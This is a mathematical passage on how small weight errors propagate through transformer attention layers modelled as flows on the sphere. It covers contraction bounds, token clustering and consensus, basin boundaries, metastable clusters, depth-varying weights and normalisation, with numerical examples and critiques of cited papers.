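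Here the "state" is the gap between the two copies, and the input is the velocity error $u(s) = f(Y(s),\theta) - f(Y(s),\theta')$. Contraction gives

$$e(t) \le e^{-ct} e(0) + \int_0^t e^{-c(t-s)} \|u(s)\|\, ds \le e^{-ct}e(0) + \frac1c \max_{s \le t}\|u(s)\|.$$

Besides a fixed weight error, this form covers a changed prompt through its first term, and $u$ can include rounding in the arithmetic and weight errors that differ from layer to layer.

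The integral also shows that the last few layers of a contracting stack cause most of the final error. With $c = 1$, an error shrinks to less than one per cent of its original size within five units of depth. In the expanding stack considered earlier, by contrast, the first of ten layers caused half of the final error.

If the condition holds only in part of the state space, the bound applies only while both copies remain there. Suppose the condition holds for all states within distance $r$ of the original trajectory. If $M\varepsilon/c < r$, the second copy cannot leave this neighbourhood, so the bound holds at every depth. With a larger weight error, the second copy might leave, and the bound would then no longer apply.

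### Does attention satisfy the condition?

*Flowing Through Layers* (Fein-Ashley, 2025) offers contraction as an explanation for the robustness of transformers. It proves that perturbations decay exponentially if the combined attention and feed-forward map has a negative one-sided constant, but it assumes this condition rather than deriving it from the attention formula. It also treats the state as a single token's vector, whereas attention updates each token based on all the others.

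The experiment doesn't test the assumption either. Fein-Ashley follows two trajectories of a ten-dimensional linear system $\dot x = Ax$, with $A$ chosen to be stable, and the gap between them shrinks as predicted. The system contains no attention. The paper also treats eigenvalues with negative real parts as enough for the one-sided condition, which they are not. For example, the matrix

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} -1 & 10 \\ 0 & -1\end{pmatrix}$$

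has only the eigenvalue $-1$, but a difference of length 1 in the second coordinate grows to length 3.7 at $t = 1$ before it decays.

Real layers take steps of finite size, which adds another requirement. One Euler step of size $h$ changes the squared distance between two states by a factor of at most

$$1 - 2ch + L^2h^2,$$

which is below 1 only if $h < 2c/L^2$. For the earlier example $\dot x = -3x$, where $c = L = 3$, the step must be smaller than 2/3, which is why a step of size 1 made differences grow.

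Under Fein-Ashley's theorem for layers, differences should shrink at the full rate $e^{-ct}$ whenever the steps are small enough, but the proof requires roughly $L^2 \le 2c^2$. One counterexample is a system that spirals inward, with decay at rate 1 and rotation at speed 3, so that $c = 1$ and $L = \sqrt{10}$. Ten steps of size 0.1 reduce a difference to 0.59 of its initial size, rather than the claimed 0.37. A single step of size 1 triples the difference. The theorem holds with a slightly slower rate, but only for small steps.

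Suppose attention without normalisation contracts everywhere, and compare a state in which every token equals $x$ with one in which every token equals $y$. The attention shares add up to 1, so the velocities are $Vx$ and $Vy$, and the contraction condition becomes $\langle V(x-y), x-y\rangle \le -c\|x-y\|^2$. The symmetric part of $V$ must therefore have only negative eigenvalues, which ordinary training does not enforce.

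No smooth flow on the sphere can contract everywhere, whatever its weights and with or without feed-forward layers. We can run the differential equation backwards from any point, so every point of the sphere is the end point of some trajectory. The end points therefore include opposite points, which are at distance 2. If the flow had shrunk all distances by a factor $e^{-ct}$, no two end points could be more than $2e^{-ct}$ apart. The same argument applies to lists of $n$ tokens.

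A single large layer can avoid this restriction because its outputs don't have to cover the whole sphere. For example, adding a fixed vector of length 10 to every unit vector and then normalising maps the sphere into a cap with an angular radius of 5.7 degrees. This layer contracts everywhere, but only because its output hardly depends on its input.

For smooth flows, contraction is possible only in a region. The simplest attention flow shows where. Set $V = I$ and $\beta = 0$, so that every token receives an equal share and each one moves towards the plain average $\mathcal M$ of all tokens:

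$$\dot z_i = P_{z_i}\mathcal M, \qquad \mathcal M = \frac1n\sum_j z_j.$$

This is the Kuramoto model on the sphere, a standard model of how oscillators synchronise. For two points $X$ and $Y$ that follow the same average, Chen, Lin and Parmaksiz (2026), in *Uniform-in-Time Propagation of Chaos for the Kuramoto Model on the Sphere*, calculate

$$\frac{d}{dt}\|X-Y\|^2 = -\langle X+Y, \mathcal M\rangle\, \|X-Y\|^2.$$

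If both points lie within an angle $\alpha < 90°$ of the direction of $\mathcal M$, their distance shrinks at a rate of at least $\|\mathcal M\|\cos\alpha$. For $\|\mathcal M\| = 0.9$ and $\alpha = 30°$, this lower bound is 0.78. On the far side of the sphere, the rate changes sign and the points separate, so contraction happens only near a forming cluster.

### When the tokens reach consensus

Attention tends to create such clusters. Rodríguez Abella and colleagues describe attention as a consensus algorithm, which in control theory is a rule by which agents repeatedly move towards a weighted average of one another's states. Attention differs from most such algorithms because its averaging weights depend on the current states.

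Kuehn and Yoon (2026), in *Spectral Selection in Symmetric Self-Attention Dynamics*, recall a theorem by Geshkovski and colleagues. If $V = I$ and all tokens start in an open hemisphere, they converge exponentially to a single point, whatever $Q$ and $K$ are. Uniformly random tokens start in an open hemisphere with probability 1 when there are at least as many dimensions as tokens, for example 1,024 tokens in 4,096 dimensions, but the tokens of a real prompt are not random.

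The rate in that theorem depends on the starting positions and gets worse as the number of tokens grows. Chen, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Quantitative Clustering in Mean-Field Transformer Models*, prove explicit rates for a version of the attention flow that divides by $n$ instead of by the softmax sum. With $V = I$, suppose all tokens lie within an angle $\alpha$ of some direction and

$$10\,(1+\sqrt\beta)\tan\alpha \le 1.$$

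Then the $W_2$ distance to the final cluster decays at the rate $e^\beta/20$, regardless of the number of tokens. The cap has an angle of only 5.7 degrees for $\beta = 0$ and 2.9 degrees for $\beta = 1$. The factor $e^\beta$ comes from the missing softmax sum, so the corresponding rate for ordinary attention is about 1/20. The proven rate is conservative, since linearising the softmax flow around a tight cluster gives a rate of 1 for the differences between tokens.

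The paper's main theorem allows tokens anywhere on the sphere, but it requires the starting distribution to have a square-integrable density and a mean of length $R_0 > 0$. Attention must also be nearly uniform, with $\beta$ below a threshold that depends on the distribution. Under these conditions, the distance to a single cluster decays at least as fast as $e^{-t/100}$ after a waiting time $T_0$.

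A more general version keeps $V = I$ and lets a fixed symmetric matrix determine the scores. Attention may then deviate from uniform by at most a universal constant times $R_0^6$, which is one millionth of the constant when $R_0 = 0.1$. Chen and colleagues state, but do not prove, that the main theorem extends to query and key matrices that vary with depth if these matrices and their rates of change stay small.

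The paper's explicit formula for a sufficient waiting time contains the term $10^{41}(d-1)R_0^{-14}$, multiplied by at least 8. Even in the most favourable case, this waiting time exceeds $10^{41}$ units of depth. The true waiting time is surely far shorter, and according to the paper a longer argument would improve the dependence on $R_0$, but the theorem can't guarantee any clustering within 96 layers.

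Sharp attention can prevent consensus. In an example on the circle with $\beta = 100$, one third of the mass starts in a narrow band around one point and two thirds in a narrow band around the opposite point. Each band contracts, but the two never merge, and the mean is not zero. The sign of $V$ also matters. For symmetric weights with $Q^\top K = V$, Kuehn and Yoon find that two tokens end up on opposite sides of the sphere if all eigenvalues of $V$ are negative.

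Even complete consensus is weaker than contraction. Consensus brings the tokens of one copy together, but two copies can gather at different points. This is unavoidable with $Q = K = V = I$, because rotating every token in the prompt rotates the whole trajectory. If the tokens of one prompt gather at a point $p$, those of the rotated prompt gather at the rotated point, which differs from $p$ unless the rotation leaves $p$ fixed. On the circle, the two copies stay exactly as far apart as they started, while the tokens within each prompt converge.

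### A bound in two stages

Chen, Lin and Parmaksiz address this difficulty for the Kuramoto model. They draw $n$ tokens at random from a smooth distribution and bound the $W_2$ distance between the tokens and the distribution at all depths simultaneously.

Contraction alone cannot keep the error bounded at every depth, because a smooth distribution with mass everywhere on the sphere still has some mass everywhere at each finite depth, including on the far side, where points separate. A single bound also cannot cover every starting distribution, because two tiny perturbations of the uniform distribution can gather at opposite points. The theorem therefore requires a starting distribution with a nonzero mean and a density that is not too concentrated.

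The proof uses a Grönwall-type bound up to some depth $T$. The distance between any two Kuramoto flows grows at most like $e^t$. The estimate of $L$ from the attention formula would give $e^{2t}$ for the same model, so the one-sided condition is useful even when its constant is positive.

After $T$, the proof relies on synchronisation. Let $R_t$ be the length of the average token, which is 1 when all tokens coincide. In the Kuramoto model $R_t$ never decreases, and in high dimensions the deficit $1 - R_t$ eventually shrinks at a rate close to 2. The important step is a bound on how much the direction of the average can still change. If $R_T > 1/2$, it turns by a total of at most

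$$\frac{\pi\,(1-R_T)}{2\,(2R_T-1)}$$

radians over the whole remaining depth. For $R_T = 0.99$ this is 0.016 radians, or 0.9 degrees. Two populations that are close together and nearly synchronised at depth $T$ therefore cannot drift far apart later. The estimate works even if a few tokens never join the cluster, as happens when a token sits exactly opposite the average.

Writing $\mu_t^n$ for the distribution of the $n$ tokens and $\mu_t$ for the smooth one, the two parts combine into

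$$\sup_{t \ge 0} W_2^2(\mu_t^n,\mu_t) \le C_0\Big(\sup_{t\le T}W_2^2(\mu_t^n,\mu_t) + 1 - R_T\Big).$$

Increasing $T$ makes the first term larger and the second smaller. In high dimensions, the part of the first term that grows with $T$ scales as $e^{2T}/n$ and the second term scales as $e^{-2T}$, so they balance near $T = \tfrac14\ln n$, which is about 1.7 for $n = 1{,}000$ tokens.

The constants are too large for practical use. The proof gives $C_0 \approx 1{,}241$, and $W_2^2$ on the sphere never exceeds 4, so the bound is informative only when the bracket is below 0.0032. For 1,000 tokens, each of the two balanced terms is about 0.03 before we include their constants.

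The theorem covers perturbations to the starting states, not to the weights. Chen and colleagues call the extension to transformers natural but leave it open, and they suggest the 2025 consensus theorem as a possible second stage. But if $T$ had to exceed the waiting time proven in that theorem, the exponential growth allowed in the first stage would make the combined bound useless.

*Propagation of Chaos in Contextual Flow Maps* proves a bound up to depth $T$ that is linear in the weight error. But after $T$ the two copies still follow different equations, so the error continues to affect them even when the tokens in each copy have merged.

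### A weight error at consensus

Once every token equals $x$, the attention average is $x$ itself and the flow reduces to

$$\dot x = P_x V x.$$

The query and key matrices have dropped out, so errors in them no longer have any effect. Errors in $V$ still do.

In two dimensions, let the original copy have $V = I$, so that its cluster stays still. Let the other copy have

$$V' = \begin{pmatrix}1 & -\varepsilon\\ \varepsilon & 1\end{pmatrix}.$$

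The perturbed copy's cluster keeps rotating at speed $\varepsilon$. With $\varepsilon = 0.001$, the two copies are 5.5 degrees apart at $t = 96$ and on opposite sides of the circle at $t \approx 3{,}142$. Both copies have reached perfect consensus, but no small bound on the distance between them holds at every depth.

The error stays bounded if $V$ favours one direction. Let $V$ be diagonal with eigenvalues 1 and 0.5, so that the gap between them is $g = 0.5$, and write $x = (\cos\varphi, \sin\varphi)$. The angle then follows

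$$\dot\varphi = -\frac g2 \sin 2\varphi,$$

which pulls the cluster towards the first axis from any start within 90 degrees of it. An error $\varepsilon$ in both off-diagonal entries changes the equation to

$$\dot\varphi = -\frac g2\sin2\varphi + \varepsilon\cos2\varphi.$$

The cluster now comes to rest where $\tan 2\varphi = 2\varepsilon/g$, so the limit direction has turned by

$$\varphi^* = \tfrac12\arctan\frac{2\varepsilon}{g}.$$

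For $\varepsilon = 0.01$ this is 1.15 degrees, or a distance of 0.02. Near the first axis the equation contracts at rate $g$, so the ceiling $M\varepsilon/c$ with $M = 1$ and $c = g$ is also 0.02. A rotating error of the same size also turns the cluster by 1.15 degrees, whereas under $V = I$ it would have turned the cluster forever. This holds approximately if the tokens have not quite merged, because differences between them decay at rate 1 near the limit.

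The error can be larger before the cluster settles. If both copies start at 80 degrees from the first axis, where the flow separates nearby points, the gap between them reaches about 2 degrees before settling at 1.15. If they start at 89 degrees, the gap peaks at about 20 degrees around $t = 7$, and if they start even closer to 90 degrees, they can converge to different limits. The ceiling of 0.02 applies only to copies that start close to the first axis.

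### The cost of forgetting errors

A contracting flow cannot distinguish between a difference caused by a weight error and one caused by the prompt. It shrinks both. For the one-dimensional model $\dot x = -cx + \theta$ we can compare them exactly. Two prompts that start a distance $D_0$ apart are $D_0e^{-ct}$ apart at depth $t$, while a weight error $\varepsilon$ has caused a shift of $(\varepsilon/c)(1-e^{-ct})$. Dividing the second by the first gives

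$$\frac{\text{weight error}}{\text{remaining prompt difference}} = \frac{\varepsilon}{c\,D_0}\left(e^{ct}-1\right).$$

This is the Grönwall expression with $c$ in place of $L$. The error is bounded in absolute terms but grows exponentially relative to the information the model retains about its prompt. With $c = 1$, $\varepsilon = 0.001$ and $D_0 = 2$, the error equals the retained information at $t = 7.6$, the same depth at which the Grönwall bound stopped being informative.

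Milder contraction has the same problem. Suppose we allow a 96-layer model to shrink prompt differences to one tenth of their original size. If each layer counts as one unit of depth, this allows $c = 0.024$. The weight error at the end is then 0.038, compared with 0.096 if the errors added up without contraction. Contraction reduces the error by a factor of 2.6 but the prompt difference by a factor of 10, so the ratio of error to prompt difference becomes almost four times as large.

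At consensus, a language model would compute the same next-token prediction at every position, because all positions share one hidden state. With $V = I$, the common direction still depends on the prompt. This can be useful, and Chen and colleagues note that encoder models such as BERT supply the average token vector for tasks like classification and retrieval. But the rotating weight error also accumulated in this direction. An eigenvalue gap stops the accumulation by pulling the cluster to the first axis or its opposite, so at infinite depth the prompt determines only which of these two end points the cluster reaches.

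A model of finite depth can end before its tokens all merge. Rodríguez Abella and colleagues report that under some conditions tokens first form several clusters that last for a while before merging, so a model that ends during this phase keeps the distinctions between clusters. A trained model could also contract only in directions that do not affect its output, which would damp errors there without losing useful information. None of the theorems shows that training produces this kind of contraction.

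## When a small weight change leads to a different end state

A smooth attention flow can contract only in part of its state space. Elsewhere, two copies of a model can settle in different end states, or one can settle while the other keeps moving. More accurate weights then delay the separation or make it rarer, but they don't always make it smaller.

### Drift when nothing pulls the tokens back

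Suppose $V = I$ and all tokens have merged into one cluster. The cluster is then at rest wherever it happens to be, so nothing corrects a displacement. An antisymmetric error in $V$ makes it rotate forever, as shown earlier. A symmetric error instead gives it a destination. In two dimensions, let the second copy have

$$V' = I + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{diag}(1,-1),$$

and let $\theta$ be the angle between its cluster and the first axis. The flow $\dot x = P_x V' x$ becomes $\dot\theta = -\varepsilon \sin 2\theta$, and its solution is

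$$\tan\theta(t) = \tan\theta(0)\, e^{-2\varepsilon t}.$$

Start both copies at 80 degrees. The original stays there. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the second copy passes 45 degrees at $t \approx 87$ and then approaches 0. Its final error is 80 degrees, and it would be 80 degrees for any other positive $\varepsilon$. If $\varepsilon$ is negative, the cluster goes to 90 degrees instead, and the final error is 10 degrees. The error at depth $t$, in degrees, is as follows:

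| $\varepsilon$ | $t = 24$ | $t = 96$ | $t = 1{,}000$ | limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 5.9 | 40 | 80 | 80 |
| 0.001 | 0.5 | 2.1 | 42 | 80 |
| 0.0001 | 0.05 | 0.2 | 2.2 | 80 |

The solution depends on $\varepsilon$ and $t$ only through their product, so weights that are ten times more accurate produce the same path at one tenth of the speed. At any fixed depth, the error vanishes as $\varepsilon$ shrinks to zero, but however small $\varepsilon$ is, the error tends to 80 degrees as the depth grows. Therefore, no bound of the form $C\varepsilon$ can hold at every depth here.

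Over a fixed depth, though, this failure causes only a small error. The cluster never moves faster than $\varepsilon$, so the error is at most $\varepsilon t$. For $\varepsilon = 0.001$ and 96 layers, that is 5.5 degrees. The error grows at most linearly, far below the exponential growth that a Grönwall bound allows.

A trained value matrix will not equal the identity, but a small error can still change the end state if the gap between the matrix's two largest eigenvalues is not large compared with the error. If the gap is 0.002 and the error has size 0.01, the error largely determines where the cluster ends up.

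### How strongly a real layer pulls

*Asymptotic Analysis of Discrete-Time Self-Attention Dynamics in Transformers* (Altafini, 2026) calculates the restoring force for layers of finite size. The model has one attention head and no feed-forward layer. Each layer adds $\eta$ times the attention output to the token and rescales the result to length 1. Every layer uses the same weights, and the value matrix is symmetric, with eigenvalues $\lambda_1 > \lambda_2 \ge \dots \ge \lambda_d$ and $\lambda_1 > 0$.

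If all tokens sit at the top eigenvector $v_1$, two kinds of small displacement are possible. Differences between tokens shrink at each layer by the factor

$$\frac{1}{1+\eta\lambda_1}.$$

If instead all tokens turn together towards another eigenvector $v_h$, the displacement changes by the factor

$$\frac{1+\eta\lambda_h}{1+\eta\lambda_1}.$$

Both factors are below 1 in absolute value, but if the most negative eigenvalue is larger than $\lambda_1$ in absolute value, this requires a small enough $\eta$. Consensus at $v_1$ or $-v_1$ is therefore stable. Consensus at any other eigenvector is unstable, because a small turn towards $v_1$ grows. The most positive eigenvalue determines which consensus is stable, even if a negative eigenvalue is larger in absolute value.

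The second factor can be much closer to 1 than the first. Altafini tests the model with the trained attention weights of ALBERT-large, which shares weights across its 24 layers and has 16 heads and 1,024 coordinates per token. With several heads, the product of the output matrix and the combined value matrices replaces $V$. In ALBERT-large, the top eigenvalue of this product is 2.07. With $\eta = 1$, differences between tokens near consensus would shrink to about a third of their size at each layer, and to 0.4 per cent of their original size after five layers. If the second eigenvalue were 90 per cent of the first, a common turn would shrink by only 7 per cent per layer, and about a fifth of it would remain after 24 layers.

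In the simulation's 1,000 runs with ten tokens each, the tokens quickly gathered at one point. They turned more slowly towards $v_1$ or $-v_1$, and Altafini reports that this alignment was still incomplete at layer 24. So even with trained attention weights, a 24-layer model can end before the restoring force has finished aligning the tokens' shared direction. The simulation omits ALBERT's feed-forward layers, and its matrix is not symmetric, so the multi-head theorem applies only heuristically.

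### Starting near a boundary

Because both $v_1$ and $-v_1$ attract, some surface must separate the prompts that end at one from those that end at the other. The starting states that lead to a given limit form its basin of attraction. A weight error can move the boundary between two basins, which may put a prompt in a different basin.

In the earlier example of a cluster with $V = \mathrm{diag}(1, 0.5)$, an error of 0.01 in both off-diagonal entries turned the top eigenvector by 1.15 degrees. The boundary between the two basins turns by the same angle, from 90 to 91.15 degrees measured from the first axis. A cluster that starts at 90.5 degrees therefore ends at 180 degrees in the original and at 1.15 degrees in the copy, which are nearly opposite directions.

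Unlike the drift, this happens fast. The distance from the boundary grows by a factor of about $e^{0.5}$ per unit of depth, so both clusters are halfway to their end points at $t \approx 9$ and have nearly reached them at $t = 24$. Each copy contracts near its end point, but the two end points are different.

More accurate weights reduce the number of prompts affected but do little to slow the separation. With an error of 0.0001, the boundary moves by 0.0115 degrees. A cluster that starts in the strip the boundary crosses still ends on the wrong side, and it is halfway there after about 18 units of depth. For a start drawn at random from the circle, the chance of switching sides is the angle the boundary moves divided by 180 degrees, which is 0.64 per cent for the larger error and about 1 in 16,000 for the smaller.

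High dimension does not itself change this chance. A random direction in 4,096 dimensions typically lies within about a degree of the boundary, because its component along any given eigenvector is only about 1/64. But when the top eigenvector turns, most of the boundary moves by less than the angle of the turn, and the two effects cancel exactly. A large matrix is still more exposed, because its top eigenvalues may lie close together, in which case the same weight error turns the top eigenvector further.

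In Altafini's ALBERT runs, some prompts went to $v_1$ and others to $-v_1$, so trained attention weights can produce two basins. He did not perturb the weights, so we don't know how many of the 1,000 runs a small weight change would have sent to the opposite end state.

### Balanced prompts

Without a preferred axis, a boundary can exist in the space of token populations. The Kuramoto model has one at the uniform distribution. This distribution has an average of zero, and Chen and colleagues point out that tiny changes can send it to opposite points.

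A weight error alone cannot move the tokens out of balance when their average $\mathcal M$ is zero, because an error $\Delta V$ changes the pull on each token by $\Delta V\,\mathcal M$.

A weight error has a limited effect on a nearly uniform population of tokens. While the tokens remain almost uniform, their average grows at the rate $1 - 1/d$. In high dimension, an average of length 0.001 needs about 7 units of depth to approach length 1, and over that depth a weight error of size $\varepsilon$ can turn its direction by roughly $7\varepsilon$ radians. A change in the prompt that shifts the average by 0.002 could reverse the direction, so in this model near-balance is much more dangerous for errors in the prompt than for errors in the weights.

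Chen and colleagues also prove that if a starting distribution does synchronise, any distribution that starts close enough to it stays close at every depth. How close it must start depends on the synchronising distribution. The initial difference may grow until the tokens have nearly merged, so it must be smaller for prompts whose tokens merge late.

### Two opposite groups

Tokens can also settle into two groups, one at an eigenvector and the other at its opposite, which Altafini calls a bipartite consensus. He proves that when attention is uniform, every such state is unstable and almost all starting states lead to a single cluster. When attention depends on the tokens, a bipartite state can be stable, because each token can attend mostly to its own group.

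His stability conditions are long, but for two groups of equal size at $\pm v_1$ and a positive $\lambda_2$ they reduce to one inequality. Let $b$ be the score that a token at $v_1$ gives to its own group. The score for the opposite group is then $-b$, and the average of the tokens it attends to is $\tanh(b)\,v_1$. This average holds the token in place with strength $\lambda_1\tanh b$. If all tokens in both groups tilt towards $v_2$, their common tilt reinforces itself with strength $\lambda_2$. The state is stable if the first effect is stronger:

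$$\tanh b > \frac{\lambda_2}{\lambda_1}.$$

This requires $b > 0.549$ when $\lambda_2/\lambda_1 = 0.5$ and $b > 1.83$ when the ratio is 0.95. An error in the query or key matrix changes $b$, so it can create or destroy an end state.

We can follow this for two tokens with $V = \mathrm{diag}(1, 0.5)$ and $Q^{\top}K = bI$. If one token starts at $v_1$ and the other at $-v_1$, and both then tilt by an angle $\varphi$ towards $v_2$, the tilt obeys

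$$\dot\varphi = \sin\varphi\cos\varphi\,\big(0.5 - \tanh(b\cos^2\varphi)\big).$$

At $b = 0.56$, the tokens return to opposite sides if the initial tilt is below 7.9 degrees. At $b = 0.55$, the limit is 2.0 degrees. If both copies start with a tilt of 5 degrees, this difference of 0.01 in $b$ changes the end state from two groups to one. The tokens in the $b = 0.56$ copy end up opposite each other, while those in the $b = 0.55$ copy meet at $v_2$, and the slightest asymmetry then moves them to $v_1$ or $-v_1$.

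The second copy takes about 175 units of depth to reach a tilt of 45 degrees. At $t = 96$ the two copies have tilts of 2.8 and 7.3 degrees, so a network of that depth would end long before the two outcomes became distinct.

In Altafini's simulations, stable bipartite states were rare and had very small basins. In one example with ten tokens in three dimensions, the tokens returned to their two groups after a very small perturbation, but after a slightly larger one, two tokens crossed to the other side and all ten merged. With several attention heads, he has found no stable bipartite state by calculation or simulation, and none appeared in the ALBERT runs. A weight error therefore seems unlikely to switch a trained model between one group and two, at least in this simplified form.

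### Clusters that outlast the network

Clusters that are certain to merge eventually can still stay separate for a very long time. Mathematicians call this state metastable. Two papers study it in attention models: *Dynamic Metastability in the Self-Attention Model* (Geshkovski, Koubbi and colleagues, 2024) and *Emergence of Meta-Stable Clustering in Mean-Field Transformer Models* (Bruno, Pasqualotto and Agazzi, 2025).

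A case with two clusters shows where the long lifetime comes from. Set $Q = K = V = I$ and place half of the tokens at one point and half at another, separated by an angle $\omega$. A token gives the other cluster the attention share $1/(1 + e^{\beta(1-\cos\omega)})$. Each cluster moves towards the other at this share times $\sin\omega$, so

$$\dot\omega = -\frac{2\sin\omega}{1 + e^{\beta(1-\cos\omega)}}.$$

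The clusters always merge if they start less than 180 degrees apart, but when $\beta$ is large, they give each other almost no attention and approach extremely slowly. Moving from 90 to 45 degrees apart takes a depth of 1.3 for $\beta = 1$, 16 for $\beta = 5$ and about 1,125 for $\beta = 10$. At $\beta = 10$, they move only half a degree closer in 96 layers, so a network of that depth would show two separate clusters throughout, even though the theorem that these tokens reach consensus is true.

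If the entries of the query matrix are 1 per cent too small in the second copy, the effect is the same as lowering $\beta$ from 10 to 9.9. The clusters in the second copy are then 45 degrees apart at a depth of about 1,030 instead of 1,125. At that depth, the clusters in the original are still about 75 degrees apart. The separations in the two copies differ by only 0.05 degrees at $t = 96$, and they are equal at infinite depth because both pairs merge at the same midpoint. A comparison at either of these depths would miss the large error in between.

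Metastability therefore protects a network of moderate depth from small weight changes, because the clusters barely move in either copy. In a model that applies one block many times, metastability can make the number of passes before two clusters merge very sensitive to the weights. When $\beta$ is large, lowering it by 1 cuts the metastable state's lifetime by more than half.

Such long lifetimes are harder to achieve with several heads. Suppose 16 heads contribute equally, 15 of them with $\beta = 10$ and one that attends uniformly. That one head pulls the clusters together, and the angle between them falls from 90 to 45 degrees in about 12 units of depth instead of 1,125. This may partly explain why tokens merged so quickly in the ALBERT runs, where trained query and key matrices in 16 heads acted together.

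### Weights that keep changing with depth

All the examples so far use the same weights at every depth. An ordinary language model has different weights in each layer, so the end state may keep moving or may not exist.

Massucco and colleagues prove a theorem about the long-time behavior of such models when $V = Q^{\top}K$. They assign the tokens an interaction energy that depends on the current weights. The tokens' motion always lowers this energy, and lowers it faster when they move faster. The energy can otherwise change only when the weights do, and a weight change can raise or lower it even if the tokens stand still.

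If the running total of energy that the changing weights supply has an upper limit, the tokens can lose only a finite amount of energy over infinite depth, because their energy cannot fall below a fixed minimum. The theorem then follows in two steps. First, the tokens' speed must tend to zero. Second, any arrangement they approach along some sequence of depths must be at rest under some weights that the model approaches along the same sequence. The running total has an upper limit if the weight distribution travels a finite total distance, for instance because its changes shrink like $1/t^2$.

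Two copies can still end up far apart. In the drift example, both copies have constant weights and satisfy the theorem, yet they come to rest 80 degrees apart. Even within one copy, the tokens might approach different arrangements along different sequences of depths.

Massucco and colleagues illustrate the theorem by simulating tokens on an ordinary sphere with 1, 10 or 100 heads. In one simulation, every head's matrix is pulled back towards the identity while random noise disturbs it. The token positions, averaged over 20 runs, settled by a depth of about 16 to 20. A measure of the tokens' squared speed fell roughly in inverse proportion to the number of heads, with a fitted exponent of $-0.93$, so with few heads the noise kept the tokens moving. Averaging over 20 runs also removes much of the random motion, so the settled positions describe typical behaviour better than they describe any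 single run.

The other simulation has no noise, but the target of each matrix oscillates periodically. The tokens kept moving throughout the run, which ended at $t = 20$. Adding heads did not slow them down, as the fitted exponent lay between $-0.06$ and $0.07$. Moving tokens keep losing energy, so by the energy balance, the oscillating weights must keep supplying it for the motion to continue.

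The authors take this as evidence that their assumption is necessary. It shows that settling can fail without the assumption, but tokens can sometimes settle even when the weights oscillate forever. If $V(t) = (2 + \cos t)\,I$, a single cluster stays at rest because the pull on it always points along its own direction. The weights travel an infinite distance in this case, but the total energy they supply stays bounded.

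Neither simulation compares two copies with slightly different weights. Tokens that never settle in one copy can still stay close to those in the other. Suppose the top eigenvector of $V(t)$ keeps turning and the cluster follows it at a short distance, with the flow still contracting around this moving target. If the second copy's weights are within $\varepsilon$ of the original's at every depth, its cluster follows the same target, and the distance between the two copies' tokens stays of order $\varepsilon$ divided by the contraction rate.

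A small weight change can lead to a different end state when the top eigenvector of $V(t)$ turns almost too fast for a cluster to follow. Suppose $V(t)$ has eigenvalues 1 and 0.5, and its top eigenvector turns by 0.245 radians, or 14 degrees, per unit of depth. A cluster can follow if this speed is at most 0.25, half the gap between the eigenvalues. With the original weights, the cluster therefore keeps up, staying 39 degrees behind the eigenvector.

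If the second eigenvalue is 0.505 in the other copy, that cluster also keeps up, but lags by 1.7 degrees more. If the second eigenvalue is 0.52, half the gap is only 0.24 and the cluster gradually falls behind. At $t \approx 64$ it is on the opposite side from the original, and at $t \approx 128$ the two coincide again. Increasing the weight error from 0.005 to 0.02 therefore raises the largest angle between the two clusters from less than 2 degrees to 180. The example has a single cluster and a perfectly steady rotation, but it shows that a complete reversal can develop within the depth of a real model without an unusual starting position.

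### Which failures fit into a real stack

In a stack of 24 to 96 layers, how fast a failure develops matters more than how large it eventually becomes. For small errors, drift is at most $\varepsilon$ per layer, and long-lived clusters hardly move. These two failures become serious when a model passes its hidden states through the same block hundreds of times. Crossing a basin boundary or losing a rotating target can completely separate two copies of a model within an ordinary stack.

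We don't know how often this happens in trained language models. Massucco and colleagues cite numerical evidence that learned weights that vary with depth may prevent clustering altogether. A model with such weights might have no fixed end states and so no permanent basins, but two copies of it could still separate wherever nearby trajectories diverge.

Averaging over prompts can also hide such failures. In the example with $V = \mathrm{diag}(1, 0.5)$ and a weight error of $\varepsilon = 0.01$, 99.4 per cent of random starts end 1.15 degrees from where they should, and the remaining 0.6 per cent end about 179 degrees away. The mean final error is 2.3 degrees, half of it from the reversed cases. When $\varepsilon$ is small, both halves shrink in proportion to it, so the mean shrinks as it would in a stable system, while the largest error stays close to 180 degrees.

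## What normalisation bounds and what it does not

Normalisation limits the length of the vectors inside a model. This also limits the distance between corresponding vectors in two copies of the model, but only trivially, because two points on the unit sphere are at most 2 apart even if the copies have unrelated weights. A useful bound must shrink with the weight error, and limiting the vectors' length does not guarantee that.

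### Bounded states, exploding errors

Suppose the hidden state is a point on the unit circle at angle $\varphi$, and every layer doubles the angle:

$$\varphi(\ell+1) = 2\varphi(\ell) \pmod{2\pi}.$$

The layer sends $(a, b)$ to $(a^2 - b^2,\, 2ab)$, which has length 1 whenever $(a, b)$ does, so the state stays on the circle at every depth. But each layer doubles the angle between two nearby states. A difference of 0.000001 radians grows to 0.001 after 10 layers and to 1.05, or 60 degrees, after 20.

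A weight error that adds 0.000001 radian at every layer of the second copy also leaves the copies 1.05 radians apart after 20 layers.

States can also grow without limit while the distance between any two prompts' states stays the same. This happens when a layer adds the same fixed vector to every state at each step.

### What a normaliser does to a small error

The two common normalisers are

$$\mathrm{LayerNorm}(x) = \gamma \odot \frac{x-\mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+\kappa}} + b, \qquad \mathrm{RMSNorm}(x) = \gamma \odot \frac{x}{\sqrt{\|x\|^2/d+\kappa}}.$$

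Here $\mu$ and $\sigma^2$ are the mean and variance of the $d$ coordinates of $x$, and $\odot$ multiplies coordinate by coordinate. Training sets the scale factors $\gamma$ and the shift $b$. The constant $\kappa$, often around $10^{-5}$, prevents division by zero. If every entry of $\gamma$ is 1 and $\kappa = 0$, RMSNorm returns $\sqrt d\,x/\|x\|$. LayerNorm does the same after subtracting the mean, and then adds $b$.

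To see what happens to an error, let $u = x/\|x\|$ and move $x$ by a small vector $\delta$. To first order, the length changes by $\langle u, \delta\rangle$, so

$$\frac{x+\delta}{\|x+\delta\|} \approx \frac{x+\delta}{\|x\| + \langle u,\delta\rangle} \approx u + \frac{\delta - u\langle u,\delta\rangle}{\|x\|}.$$

The derivative of $x/\|x\|$ is therefore $(I - uu^{\top})/\|x\|$. The matrix $I - uu^\top$ removes the part of the error that points along $x$. Dividing by $\|x\|$ shrinks the remaining sideways part if $x$ is longer than 1 and enlarges it if $x$ is shorter. A sideways error of 0.1 has the following effect:

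| Length of $x$ | First-order estimate | Actual change in $x/\lVert x\rVert$ |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| 10 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.77 |

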